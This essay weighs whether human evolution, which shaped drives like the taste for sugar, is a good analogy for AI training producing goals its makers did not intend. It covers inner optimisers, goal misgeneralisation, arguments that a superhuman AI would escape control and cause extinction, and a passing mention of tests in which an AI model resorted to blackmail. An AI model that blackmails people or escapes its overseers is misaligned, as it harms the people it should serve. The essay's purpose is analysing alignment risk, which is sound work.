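# Human drives, inclusive fitness and AI alignment: is evolution a good analogy?

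## Inclusive fitness, AI training and the argument that connects them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A recurring argument in the field draws on biology. Natural selection shaped the human brain by preserving genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception, and most never think about how common their genes will be in the next generation. Proponents argue that if this happened in the one known case of a process producing general intelligence, people who train an AI towards a goal shouldn't count on getting an AI that has that goal. Critics reply that humans have stayed close to what evolution selected for, or that evolution is too unlike AI training to support conclusions about it. Judging between them takes a little biology and a rough idea of how AI training works.

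### Fitness and inclusive fitness

In the simplest sense, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves to the next generation. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives the example of moths. If 1% of a moth's young survive to breed, and the survivors average 300 offspring each, average fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. If a gene variant for dark wings hides moths from birds in a sooty city and raises survival to 1.33%, its fitness is about 4. This difference compounds over generations. If the two variants start in equal numbers, after seven generations the dark one outnumbers the light one by (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5 to 1, and makes up almost 90% of the population.

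An animal's relatives carry some of the same genes, so counting only its own young misses some of the copies. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how a gene could spread by making its carrier help kin, even if the carrier had fewer young as a result. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains this by counting copies of the gene, which spreads if it leaves more copies than rival versions do, whichever bodies carry them.

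Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, divide it into direct fitness (the individual's own offspring) and indirect fitness (the offspring that its actions add to, or take from, other individuals). They weight indirect fitness by relatedness, r, which is 1 for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin. Full siblings have a relatedness of one-half because a parent passes on one of its two copies of each gene at random, so a rare gene that one child inherits has an even chance of being in a full sibling.

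Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours help:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help. Suppose a woman forgoes one child (c = 1) to help her full sister, who can then raise three extra children (b = 3). Since r is 1/2 for full sisters, rb is 1.5, which is more than 1, so genes that dispose people to this kind of help will tend to spread. If the same help goes to a half-sister, rb is only 0.75 and the genes will tend to become rarer. If it goes to a cousin, the genes will tend to spread only if the cousin can raise more than eight extra children.

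Hamilton excluded from an individual's score whatever it owes to its social surroundings, so the three extra children above count toward their aunt's score, at half weight, and not toward their mother's. Counting them toward both gives wrong predictions about which traits spread. (Wild and West add that the average help received across the population stays in the calculation.) This way of scoring matters to the whole debate because a person without children may still have done a good deal to spread his or her genes, so childlessness alone doesn't determine someone's inclusive fitness.

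### Why a trait spread and what a creature wants

Biologists find it useful to treat organisms *as if* natural selection had designed them to maximise inclusive fitness. Wild and West italicise "as if" because natural selection has no agent, goal or foresight. As Al-Shawaf, Zreik and Buss explain in *Thirteen Misunderstandings About Natural Selection* (2018), it is only that some organisms reproduce more than others because of heritable differences. On their account, people have sex because they inherited the motivation of ancestors whose sex led to children. Reproduction explains why the urge exists, but the urge need not be a desire to reproduce.

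Their best illustration is incest aversion. The human mind relies on cues, rather than detecting genes, to recognize siblings. The main cues are years spent growing up in the same house and, for an older child, seeing its mother breastfeed the younger one. In Taiwanese "minor marriages", families betrothed a small girl to a small boy and raised them together in his parents' home. These couples later reported less sexual interest in each other than other couples did, and had fewer children and more divorces. Growing up together had triggered the aversion even though they weren't siblings. The opposite error also occurs, as siblings who grew up apart have sometimes met as adults and fallen in love.

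Hunger, lust and love of one's children are also drives, meaning motivations that evolution or learning has built into a creature. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* argues that organisms carry out the adaptations they have and do not calculate what would serve their genes. A contributor to the discussion *some humans are fitness maximizers* says that evolution may have had its reasons for installing parental love, "but that doesn't make them your reasons". Evolutionary psychologists would mostly agree. According to a comment under Nate Soares's *humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), the field took shape in the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby stopped describing animals' decisions as fitness-maximising and explained them instead by specialised adaptations that track food, mates, kin and the like.

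### Training and inner optimisers

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn an input such as a passage of text into an output. Programmers choose a loss function, which scores how bad each output is, and leave gradient descent to adjust the weights. This procedure calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats with new data.

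Reinforcement learning suits tasks where there's no correct answer to copy. The system acts, the developers' scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called reward, and the weights shift so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, each step changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, ∇ marks the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that probability, α is a fixed step size and G is the reward that followed. Reward enters only as a multiplier on the step. A commenter under Sotala's post concludes that reward measures the strength of an update, and that nobody should assume the trained network aims at it. How much follows from that is something the two sides dispute.

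*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary for what training might produce. It calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. If the network it produces also searches, for example by planning ahead, then there are two optimisers, each with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimizer and the network the mesa-optimizer; plainer names are the outer process and the inner optimiser. In their account, evolution is an outer process and the human brain is an inner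 optimiser. The essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a hungry person, whose hunger came from evolution but who worked out how to open the fridge.

Why would an outer process produce an inner optimiser at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose that training has a fixed budget P, and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour. Ready-made responses have to share the budget N ways. An ability to search, worth x, works at full strength in every situation, though building it costs f(x). Each situation therefore gets

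(P − f(x)) / N + x

and as N grows the first term shrinks and x dominates. Plants, in this picture, run on simple built-in rules, while animals with brains work out much of their behaviour on the spot. The authors concede that the model rests on questionable simplifications.

The two objectives can differ because training scores a system's behaviour, not the objective behind it. For example, an AI might be rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" would earn identical scores, so training would not favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the AI may then navigate competently to the furniture. Later writers call this goal misgeneralisation. The change of maze is a distributional shift, a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those in which it now acts. Redness is a proxy,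 something pursued for itself that used to go together with the rewarded outcome.

Pursuing a proxy can also take less computation than pursuing the goal itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain lets the child react much faster, without that reasoning. They suggest that training in complex environments might favour proxies for the same reason, though this argument relies little on biology. In a footnote, they call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They also expected inner optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

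### The argument in premises

With the vocabulary in place, the argument is short:

1. Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness. They use contraception, for example.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that count.
4. So an AI trained for X may not pursue X.

Sotala's summary of the argument leaves line 3 unstated, but the argument needs it to reach any conclusion about AI. He disputes line 1 because he doubts that fitness was ever evolution's target.

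Line 2 is ambiguous because "pursue" can refer to people's motives or to their results. As a claim about motives, it is close to common ground; Soares calls it "hopefully uncontroversial" that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. As a claim about results, it is much more open. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell and his opponent reach opposite conclusions from facts that can both be true. Cannell judges by the number of humans alive and sees an enormous success, while his opponent considers how many copies of their genes individual people could leave if they tried and sees an obvious failure.

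Line 3 depends on which part of evolution corresponds to which part of AI training. The first two columns below show the usual pairing, which is close to Hubinger and colleagues' version.

| In evolution | Supposed match in AI training | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent, including reinforcement learning | Yes. Cannell matches selection to the whole history of AI design, in which engineers try ideas and keep what works |
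| Inclusive fitness | The loss or reward function | Yes. Sotala argues that the traits under selection kept changing, while developers can hold a training goal fixed |
| The genome | The network's weights | Yes. Genes specify a brain only indirectly, as Hubinger and colleagues note, while gradient descent sets each weight directly |
| Learning within one lifetime | No separate match | Yes. Cannell pairs it with gradient descent |
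| A human being | A trained AI | Yes. Cannell thinks the right unit is humanity, and a population of AIs |
| Hunger, lust, love of children | Whatever goals the AI acquires | Little, provided that the AI has goals |
| The ancestral environment | The training data and tasks | Little |
| The modern world | Situations the AI meets after training | Little |

The rows depend on each other. If Cannell is right that gradient descent corresponds to learning within a single brain, the genome corresponds to the short program that sets up a network and its learning rule. Contraception is then no longer evidence of what happens when a network trained by gradient descent enters a new environment.

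### A weak and a strong version

People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it. Replying to a critic in the comments under his post, Sotala distinguished a weak version of the argument from a strong one. He accepts the weak version, that a drive keeps producing behaviour after the behaviour no longer has the effect that made the drive spread, so a trained AI's goal may drift from the intended one when conditions change enough. He rejects the strong version, that humans have completely broken away from fitness, so a trained AI will by default drift far enough to be catastrophic. He thinks many statements of the argument shift from one version to the other.

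Sotala's critic still thought the weak version was enough to support the alarming conclusion. The critic argued that some drives, such as curiosity or the fear of death, are so abstract that they prescribe no particular action. People have to reason about how to act on them, so their behaviour can change radically when their knowledge changes. An outside observer might think the campaign that eradicated smallpox came from a new drive to eradicate disease, although the motives behind it were ancient. An AI with a similarly abstract drive could go from helping people to killing them without any change in its goal. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the smallpox campaign and cheered it on, and that if an AI carried its goals into new situations in this way, humans would generally be pleased with the result. The critic's example shows that old drives can produce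 radically new behaviour, but it doesn't show that this behaviour will by default be disastrous by the standard of the original goal.

So evidence for one version need not support the other. The taste for ice cream is good evidence for the weak version, but it doesn't show how large the drift typically is. That most people still want children, and love the ones they have, counts against the strong version but not the weak one. Humanity is also a single case, so it can prove that something is possible but is a poor guide to how often it happens. Soares similarly separates a modest claim about human motives from a stronger one, that the future would not be particularly good if AIs valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness. He defends both, but grants that the stronger one is more open to argument.

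There are three positions on this analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that human drives tracked fitness only in the ancestral conditions under which selection shaped them, and that a trained AI's goals are liable to diverge from its makers' intentions in the same way. Cannell and Sotala argue, on different grounds, that the drives have held up well, which makes the human case mildly encouraging, if anything. Others, including Quintin Pope, hold that evolution is the wrong comparison. They argue that the behaviour an AI's training actually reinforced is a better guide to the trained AI, much as reward within a single human life builds up the learned, context-triggered influences on decisions that shard theory calls shards.

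## The case that human drives track fitness only in the ancestral environment

Alignment writers took from a dispute among students of human evolution the idea that organisms carry out adaptations rather than work out what would spread their genes. In the 1980s some anthropologists tested Darwinian explanations of behaviour by counting offspring, reasoning that people who follow an adaptive custom should have more children than their neighbours. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that this misunderstands selection, which is differential reproduction *because of* differences in design. Calling a trait an adaptation therefore means claiming that its past owners left more offspring than others because they had it. The number of children a person has now doesn't test that claim; a childless man's heart, for example, is still an adaptation for pumping blood.

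Cosmides and Tooby describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to its particular situation. Selection acts through the outcomes of many past lives and leaves behind mechanisms that worked well on average in those lives. These mechanisms continue to operate even in situations that no ancestor ever met.

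In 2007, Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* brought this argument to readers interested in AI. It compares an organism to a toaster, which does not contain its designer's intelligence and won't reshape itself to fit a whole loaf. People are far more flexible, but they use their flexibility to get what they want, and selection under older conditions largely determined what they want.

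### The taste for sugar, step by step

Yudkowsky's main example begins about fifty thousand years ago, when calories were scarce and sugar and fat were the best sources. People who liked sweet things ate more fruit, and more of them lived to have children. Over a few thousand generations, this preference became universal.

A sensor on the tongue, connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, spread through the population. It makes people want more of what they have just eaten, and the rest of the brain works out how to get it.

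An example with invented numbers shows why this was good enough. Suppose that each extra calorie up to 2,500 a day improves a person's chances of raising children, that each calorie beyond 2,500 harms them, and that pleasure rises with every calorie. Where nobody can find more than 2,000 calories a day, "eat what is most pleasant" and "eat what is best for fitness" lead to the same meals. Selection cannot favour the second rule, because people who follow either one behave identically, and the first takes much less brainpower to follow. If 5,000 calories a day became available, the same person would eat all of them under the first rule but stop at 2,500 under the second.

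Yudkowsky calls ice cream a superstimulus because it has more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. In his example, a modern person wants chocolate, plans to get it, eats it, puts on weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children, even though the taste for such food originally spread because it led to more children. Bread tastes fine even though it lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply. The LessWrong Wiki points out that if taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

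Sweeteners without calories take the separation further. Sucralose activates the same taste receptor as sugar but provides almost no energy. People who drink diet cola seek the sweet taste, though the drink has almost none of the calories that made seeking it useful to our ancestors.

Yudkowsky gives no figures for the last steps of his argument, from weight to dates to children, so the example is little evidence that sweets greatly reduce how many descendants people have. The diet cola also fits the argument poorly, since somebody who already eats too much is probably better off with it than with sugared cola. But the example does show what people want. Yudkowsky writes that he would be glad to see either chocolate or his own biochemistry redesigned so that he could enjoy the taste without the harm. He doesn't propose giving up the taste for the sake of his genes. The example therefore supports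 the weak version of the argument but doesn't show how large the loss of fitness is.

### Why there is no drive for fitness itself

If simple proxies can go wrong like this, a direct desire for fitness looks like a better design. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws*, Scott Alexander contrasts this desire with simple programs like "mate with anything that has a red dot on it". He imagines a human whose one driving goal is to have as many children as possible, and who is clever enough to think of donating to sperm banks. Such people should outbreed everyone else, yet they are extremely rare.

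One explanation is that nobody could have wanted inclusive fitness until recently. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* notes that nobody had an explicit concept of it before the 20th century. A mutation would have had to make its carriers want something they couldn't think of. A commenter under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* agrees that a gene for caring directly about inclusive fitness would have spread fairly quickly, but calls such a mutation "magical" because ordinary mutation had almost no chance of producing it.

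Pope accepts this history and uses it to argue against the analogy. In the comments under *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he argues that selection could adjust only the brain's learning process and reward circuitry. At best, these could make people value things their ancestors could form ideas about. He says it would be an "enormous coincidence" if the same circuitry also made people value inclusive fitness once scientists had described it. Another commenter, James Payor, replied that ancestral people did have related ideas, such as the number of their descendants or the power of their family, and that he values some of these. That seems right, but it is broadly consistent with Pope's account, since people came to value the versions of the goal that they could think about.

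Pope's point is compatible with the claim that human drives are tied to ancestral conditions, but it affects what that claim implies for AI. If people fail to pursue fitness because they had no concept of it while selection was shaping them, a system that has a concept of its intended goal during training may not fail in the same way. Whether training avoids this failure is a separate dispute about how evolution and AI training work.

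### Soares's three claims

Soares wrote his 2022 post because people kept objecting when he said that humans don't maximise inclusive fitness, and he suspected they were conflating several claims. He distinguishes the modest claim about human motives from a stronger one about AIs that value goodness only in the way people value fitness. A third claim is that AIs will not, by default, leave humanity a significant share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation. He argues for the first two and endorses the third without arguing for it.

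Soares supports the modest claim with some thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that does everything this enjoyment ever did for the person's genes, such as leading them to settle where food is plentiful, and does it better because it reasons further ahead. The offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for any mates the person might lose by having no feeling for art. Soares would refuse. He asks readers who would also refuse to consider whether their reason is really an estimate of how many children they and their relatives will have, or simply an attachment to scenery and art.

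He also asks parents whether they care that their children have genomes. A maximiser of inclusive fitness would have to protest that moving its children from flesh to silicon destroyed almost all the value at stake, and he asks whether a parent would do the same.

The harshest offer Soares considers is to be killed now and replaced by an entity that uses the same atoms to spread his genes as effectively as those atoms can. This is close to the best possible offer in terms of fitness, but he would refuse it. He says he would eagerly accept the same exchange if the replacement pursued what he himself would want on full reflection, so he isn't objecting to death itself. He concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since selection would probably have produced it already. The module is therefore unlikely to exist, but the test depends only on whether people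 would want it.

Shoshannah Tekofsky objected most persistently in the comments on Soares's post, saying she knew people, mostly women, who made all their major decisions by the number and quality of their future children. Rob Bensinger asked her whether such parents would consider having lots of poor children with few options, given that richer countries tend to have lower birth rates. He thought they might decide against it, but that a real fitness maximiser would be seriously tempted rather than repelled.

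Tekofsky then wrote an essay that replaced the brain surgery with pills, one of which made the healthiest foods taste best. She expected most people to take at least one of them. A reader answered that he would take the food pill to lose weight and live longer, and that having more children had not crossed his mind. In response to the other tests, Tekofsky said she would accept silicon children as long as the continuity between generations held, and would turn down the fatal exchange. She later withdrew the essay, explaining that she had been using "optimizer" in a looser sense than Soares. These are only a few people on a forum, but Tekofsky thought of herself as close to a fitness maximiser and still gave the answers that Soares would have predicted.

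Soares also makes a stronger claim, which goes beyond motives. He considers the reassuring thought that people do care about children, which seems pretty close to fitness, so an AI that cared about goodness alongside some odder things might be close enough too. He replies that the best way to satisfy a goal often lies at an extreme, where ideas that normally agree no longer do. Parents would still love children who had given up their genomes, so once that option exists, love and fitness can separate completely. Soares expects a very powerful AI to find similar options for its own version of goodness.

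Some readers object that evolution never wanted anything, so people cannot have failed it. Soares agrees, but thinks this makes matters worse. People would not give up contraception if they learned that evolution had wanted them to have more children, and an AI might be just as indifferent to what humans want, which is not very coherent either.

The evidence is weaker here than it was for motives. No parent has yet had a silicon child, so the claim that love would separate completely from fitness is a prediction. Soares also mentions the objection that an AI with a limited mind, living among other intelligent beings who need to trust it, would face much the same pressures that made humans fair and honest. He calls this wishful thinking but postpones arguing against it. Someone who finds the objection plausible can accept everything he says about humans and still reject his conclusion about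 AI.

### The sperm donors

Sperm banks are a real offer, so they leave less doubt than hypothetical ones about what people would do. Arguing against Sotala in the comments under his post, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen pointed to donors who have hundreds of children and are unremarkable except for an unusual urge to have them.

Sperm donors can have very large numbers of children. At Cryos, a big Danish sperm bank, the average donor can expect about 25. A donor in Texas told *The New York Times* in 2011 that when he asked how many children might result, he was given five as a safe estimate. He later found donors with dozens of children on the Donor Sibling Registry, a website that connects the families of donor-conceived children. Its founder knew of one man with 70, who by 2013 seems to have had more than 200. In April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch man to stop donating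 after he had fathered at least 550.

In a population of steady size, the average man has about two children. A sperm donor with 200 has a hundred times as many, and each carries half of his genes, as any child of his would. Branwen bases his remark that ordinary men are giving up more than 10,000 per cent in fitness on this comparison. Helping relatives could hardly make up the difference. A full sibling's children count half as much as a man's own, so if he passed up 198 children, his help would have to produce 396 extra nieces and nephews to break even.

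Donating sperm is also cheap. Another commenter estimates that sending it by overnight courier costs about $125 a time, which the recipient often pays, with roughly a 10% chance of pregnancy per cycle, or about $1,250 per pregnancy. Women could in principle do something similar. Ben Pace, commenting on Soares's post, observes that a woman carrying her own pregnancies could never have had more than about 50 children, but that she has hundreds of thousands of eggs, which other women could carry. Thomas Kwa adds that a woman intent on spreading her genes could also get her male relatives to donate sperm. Hardly anybody does any of this, and Branwen puts serial donors at hundreds of men out of billions.

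Branwen points out that his readers know they could donate to sperm banks and can predict what that would do for their genes, yet they don't do so, so ignorance can't explain their behavior. He expects that if sperm banks lasted for enough millennia, selection would produce men who intensely desired babies and rushed to donate. Present-day men can foresee that result but don't want to act that way now.

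Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks when these drives were under selection, so evolution didn't select for donating, and nothing more needs explaining. This is surely correct as an account of why men don't donate, and Tooby and Cosmides would say the same. But a man who wanted to spread his genes could see the point of donating even if his ancestors had never used sperm banks, just as a chess player can look for the winning move in a position he has never seen. Sotala's reply removes the suggestion that men were once aligned with fitness and later diverged from it, but it is consistent with the claim that their drives are fitted to old conditions.

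Cannell replies that some people do take the opportunity, and that evolution always works through a varied population in which a few individuals do best. How a whole population should count is central to his own position. But the known cases give less support than they seem to for the claim that some people want to maximise their offspring. The Texas donor had expected about five children, so having many children doesn't show that a man was aiming to. Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm on patients seem better candidates, but Branwen has pointed out that none of those he had read about offered colleagues money to use him as their exclusive donor, or spent his savings on a dozen surrogate mothers.

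Tekofsky argued against Pace that a rich woman who paid many surrogates would face a backlash that might outlive her and damage her children's prospects. Men face limits too, since Dutch guidelines allow a sperm donor no more than 25 children. Such limits help explain why few donors reach 200 children, but not why so few men try to reach 25.

A more serious limit is that only a few men can achieve the hundredfold gain. Sperm banks turn many applicants away, and a limited number of women want a donor. If every man tried, the average man would still have about two children. So the figures don't show that men as a whole are achieving one per cent of what they could. But if men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would compete fiercely for places, and sperm banks would not have to pay them.

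Unlike the sugar example, the donor argument gives the size of the gap, and Branwen uses it to support the strong version. He thinks an AGI (an AI as generally capable as a person) that was only as well aligned with human values as people are with inclusive fitness would bode badly for those values. This conclusion depends heavily on measuring the gap against the best a man could possibly have done. A father of two has 99% fewer children than the donor with 200, but he has still passed on his genes. An AI that delivered a hundredth of the good it was capable of might leave people much better off than they are today, or it might leave no room for them at all, so the ratio alone doesn't show how bad the outcome would be.

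### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, restated the case for a general audience in their 2025 book. The book argues, in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), that "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it".

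The book presents sucralose and birth control as things nobody could have predicted from the selection pressures on early humans. It argues that AI developers are in a similar position, because the link between what they train an AI for and what it ends up caring about will be complicated, and perhaps impossible to predict even in principle. This claim is stronger than that of the 2007 essay, which said only that old drives persist in new surroundings, and it is easier to dispute. An observer of early humans could not have foreseen the chemistry of sucralose, but one who knew about the tongue's sweetness sensor might well have guessed that rich and clever descendants would surround themselves with sweet things. Predictability therefore depends a good deal on whether the observer can inspect the drives or only the pressures that produced them.

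The book's online supplement makes the argument with an example from outside biology. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained...* imagines an AI that has learned to paint its owner's barn red. The AI may not care about red barns. It may like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and most likely it has a mixture of such preferences. All of them lead it to paint the barn red in this setting, so its behaviour doesn't show what it would pursue if it became much smarter. Another page, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, gives the same answer to people who find today's systems helpful. Helpful behaviour under typical conditions could come from a deep wish to help or from stranger drives that happen to produce the same behaviour, so the page draws its evidence from unusual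 conditions, citing tests in which an AI model resorted to blackmail.

The human case supports this weak version well. The strong version, in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, is that a sufficiently smart and persistent AI probably won't steer toward anything good. It would pursue something that looks pointless and alien to humans, even if it didn't resent its makers and nobody had given it an evil order, and human extinction "would be a side effect".

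The argument gets from the barn to extinction only if the AI's preferences differ from what its owner intended and a sufficiently powerful system would best satisfy them in a way that leaves no place for people. Human history gives much less support for this step. People have found ways to enjoy sweetness without energy and sex without conception, but most of them still have children, who carry their genes. The example of a drive being fully satisfied with nothing left of what selection favoured is Soares's silicon children, who so far exist only in a thought experiment.

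## The case that human drives have stayed in line with evolution

So far, nobody has replaced a child's genes with silicon, and humans have not died out from losing interest in having children. Two critics of the analogy start from this record. Jacob Cannell points to the size of the human population and concludes that humans score extraordinarily well by evolution's measure. Kaj Sotala argues that people still have the drives their ancestors had. Either could be right without the other, since a species might multiply for reasons that have little to do with its drives, or keep its drives and still decline.

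### Counting people

Cannell made his case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), a reply to Soares. Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. He cited human evolution as a precedent. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, describes that precedent as a distributional shift that people caused themselves by inventing things their ancestors could not have chosen, such as video games and hormonal birth control.

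Cannell accepts the precedent but thinks it turned out well. He gives the expected success of a typical great ape species a score of 1, and writes that humans score more than 10,000.

He gives no counts, but with a little over 8 billion people alive, a typical great ape species would have to number about 800,000 or fewer for his claim to hold. Conservationists' estimates for the wild apes all fall below that, from a few hundred thousand for western gorillas to under a thousand for the Tapanuli orangutan. Humans outnumber a species of 300,000 by about 27,000 to one, and a species of 100,000 by about 80,000 to one. This somewhat overstates humans' success, because apes are scarce partly because humans have hunted them and cleared their forests. But even if a typical species once had two million members, humans would outnumber it by about 4,000 to one, which is still an enormous lead, so the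 exact figure matters little.

In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell writes his inference as two lines. W is the state of the world, B(W) is how well that state satisfies human brains, and E(W) is how well it serves human genetic fitness:

W[T] = opt(W[0], B(W))

E(W[T]) = large

The first line means that between an early time 0 and a later time T, people remade the world to suit their desires, regardless of the effect on their genes. The second means that the remade world still contains a great many human genes. Nobody can write B down, so nobody can directly measure how far it departs from E. But people have been reshaping the world to suit their desires for roughly 10,000 years, and Cannell argues that if the departure had mattered much, the final score would be low.

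Humans' high score on fitness doesn't quite show that their drives have stayed in line with evolution, since the score might have been far higher. Cannell argues that success shouldn't be measured against the maximum. When a commenter guessed that the future would hold about 1% of what evolution could have got out of it, he replied that the most anyone could own is perhaps $100 trillion, and nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being rich. He defines failure as extinction or something near it, because that is the outcome predicted for humanity in the argument he is answering. His position is hard to dispute on this definition. Even a commenter who thinks evolution is too unlike AI training to be a useful guide agrees that people today meet the very low bar of not failing catastrophically at fitness.

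*Biomimetic alignment* appeals to a much longer record, proposing that AI designers study how natural selection has aligned animals' brains with their genes over the last 540 million years. That record contains many successes, but almost all of them come from animals with too little power to test Soares's concern, since they can't invent things like contraception.

### Aligned populations of misaligned people

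TekhneMakre, Cannell's opponent in the dialogue, objects that people plainly pass up chances to spread their genes. (TekhneMakre also disputes the measure, because selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, regardless of the total number of copies.) Cannell calls the failures of individuals irrelevant. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce at all, and he estimates that among humans over half of women and perhaps under half of men do. Selection works by trying many variants at once, most of which fail, and for Cannell's purposes it makes no difference whether somebody died young or decided against children.

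He even claims that a population can be perfectly aligned while nearly every member is almost completely misaligned. Averaging can produce something close to this. Suppose that each of 10,000 people puts one unit of effort into raising the next generation and ten units into a private passion. Suppose also that the passions are unrelated, so that one person's campaign for a new road tends to run up against somebody else's campaign to stop it. Unrelated efforts largely cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of people and comes to about 10 × 100 = 1,000 units. The shared effort adds up to 10,000. The population as a whole therefore pushes ten times harder towards raising the next generation than in any other direction, even though each person puts ten times more effort into a private passion.

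Different people's passions cancel out only if they are unrelated. A taste that everybody shares adds up across people, just as care for children does, and most people share the drives in dispute, such as the taste for sugar or the wish for sex without pregnancy. The problem could be worse with AI, since thousands of copies of one model would have the same quirks.

Cannell limits the argument to a world with many AIs. If the first very capable one suddenly took over, he writes, it would be like a single medieval person taking over the world by powerful magic. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well for human fitness, and concedes that the equivalent for AI would be a high risk of doom. He considers such a takeover unlikely.

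He also describes a safety mechanism. A few people consciously want as many descendants as possible, and if the other drives began to fail too often, these people's genes would become more common. A commenter accepts that evolution corrects itself in this way, because organisms with more offspring replace the rest, but points out that when engineers build a system for some other purpose, such as an AI that follows human ethics, no automatic process pulls it back towards that purpose. Cannell replied that technology evolves too, through ideas that spread when they succeed, and that the people building AI have values shaped by thousands of years of cultural evolution. That seems only a partial answer, because ideas can spread for reasons other than being good for people.

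### Numbers as a by-product

TekhneMakre's main objection is that a large population doesn't show what people wanted. More food and better tools make almost any goal easier to reach, and a species that has them will probably multiply for a while, whatever it wanted them for. Cattle are an extreme example. One commenter under Cannell's post suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle do better than humans, because humans breed them for food. Their numbers therefore don't show that cattle have robust drives.

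The objection is weaker for humans than for cattle, though. The human population grew in large part because people kept more of their babies alive, which they did partly because they loved them. Natural selection had favoured that love because it helped children survive, and with new medicine, the same love kept more of them alive. Other causes of growth fit TekhneMakre's account better. People invented engines and fertilisers for many reasons, including money. The population total combines the effects of all these causes, so we can't use it to tell how much of the growth was a by-product.

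TekhneMakre prefers to look at what people choose when they are free to choose. Very many people have sex but take care never to conceive, even though they could raise a child. Few men are very interested in donating sperm. A creature that wanted above all to spread its genes would presumably like future humanity to consist entirely of copies of itself, but hardly anyone would want this, and TekhneMakre finds the idea revolting.

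Cannell offers Elon Musk as a counterexample, a man on track for a very high inclusive fitness score without seeming to aim at it consciously. Cannell thinks the brain normally works this way, compelling people towards fitness in ways they don't understand. TekhneMakre replies by asking how many sperm donations Musk could make if he tried. The two mostly agree on the facts here but disagree about whether it matters what a person is trying to do.

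This may not matter much for the history of our species, but it matters more with AI. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have reason to keep them alive and well whatever its goals were, so good results in that period would be poor evidence about its later behaviour. TekhneMakre objects that the success of the human population could be poor evidence in the same way.

### Whether forecasts count

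TekhneMakre wrote that technology means there are "temporarily" more copies of human DNA. Cannell objected to the word "temporarily". He said that if the argument is that AI will turn out badly because humans turned out badly for evolution, the evidence has to come from the past, not from a prediction that humans *will* turn out badly for evolution. In a similar exchange under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he compared his position to seeing the numbers 0, 1, 3, 7 and concluding that the rule is probably 2ⁿ − 1. He said his opponent was rejecting that rule because of a prediction that the next number would be 31 rather than 15.

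This reply is fair to anyone who forecasts human extinction because they fear AI, since they would be assuming what they set out to prove. But TekhneMakre's forecast rests mainly on what people want now. TekhneMakre hopes and plans for a future in which copying DNA no longer matters, and argues that the intentions people state and feel are part of the historical record.

Another commenter made this point by imagining researchers who look inside an AI and see that it is plotting to kill them. They would have strong evidence of a problem even though they were still alive. Cannell agreed that observed mental states would be valid evidence, but said that merely predicting such a plot was different. This concession seems to help his opponents, because people who say they would happily leave their biological bodies behind are reporting a mental state. It's fair to ask how reliable such reports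 are, and Cannell thinks they are about as useful as opinions from 1900 were for predicting 2023.

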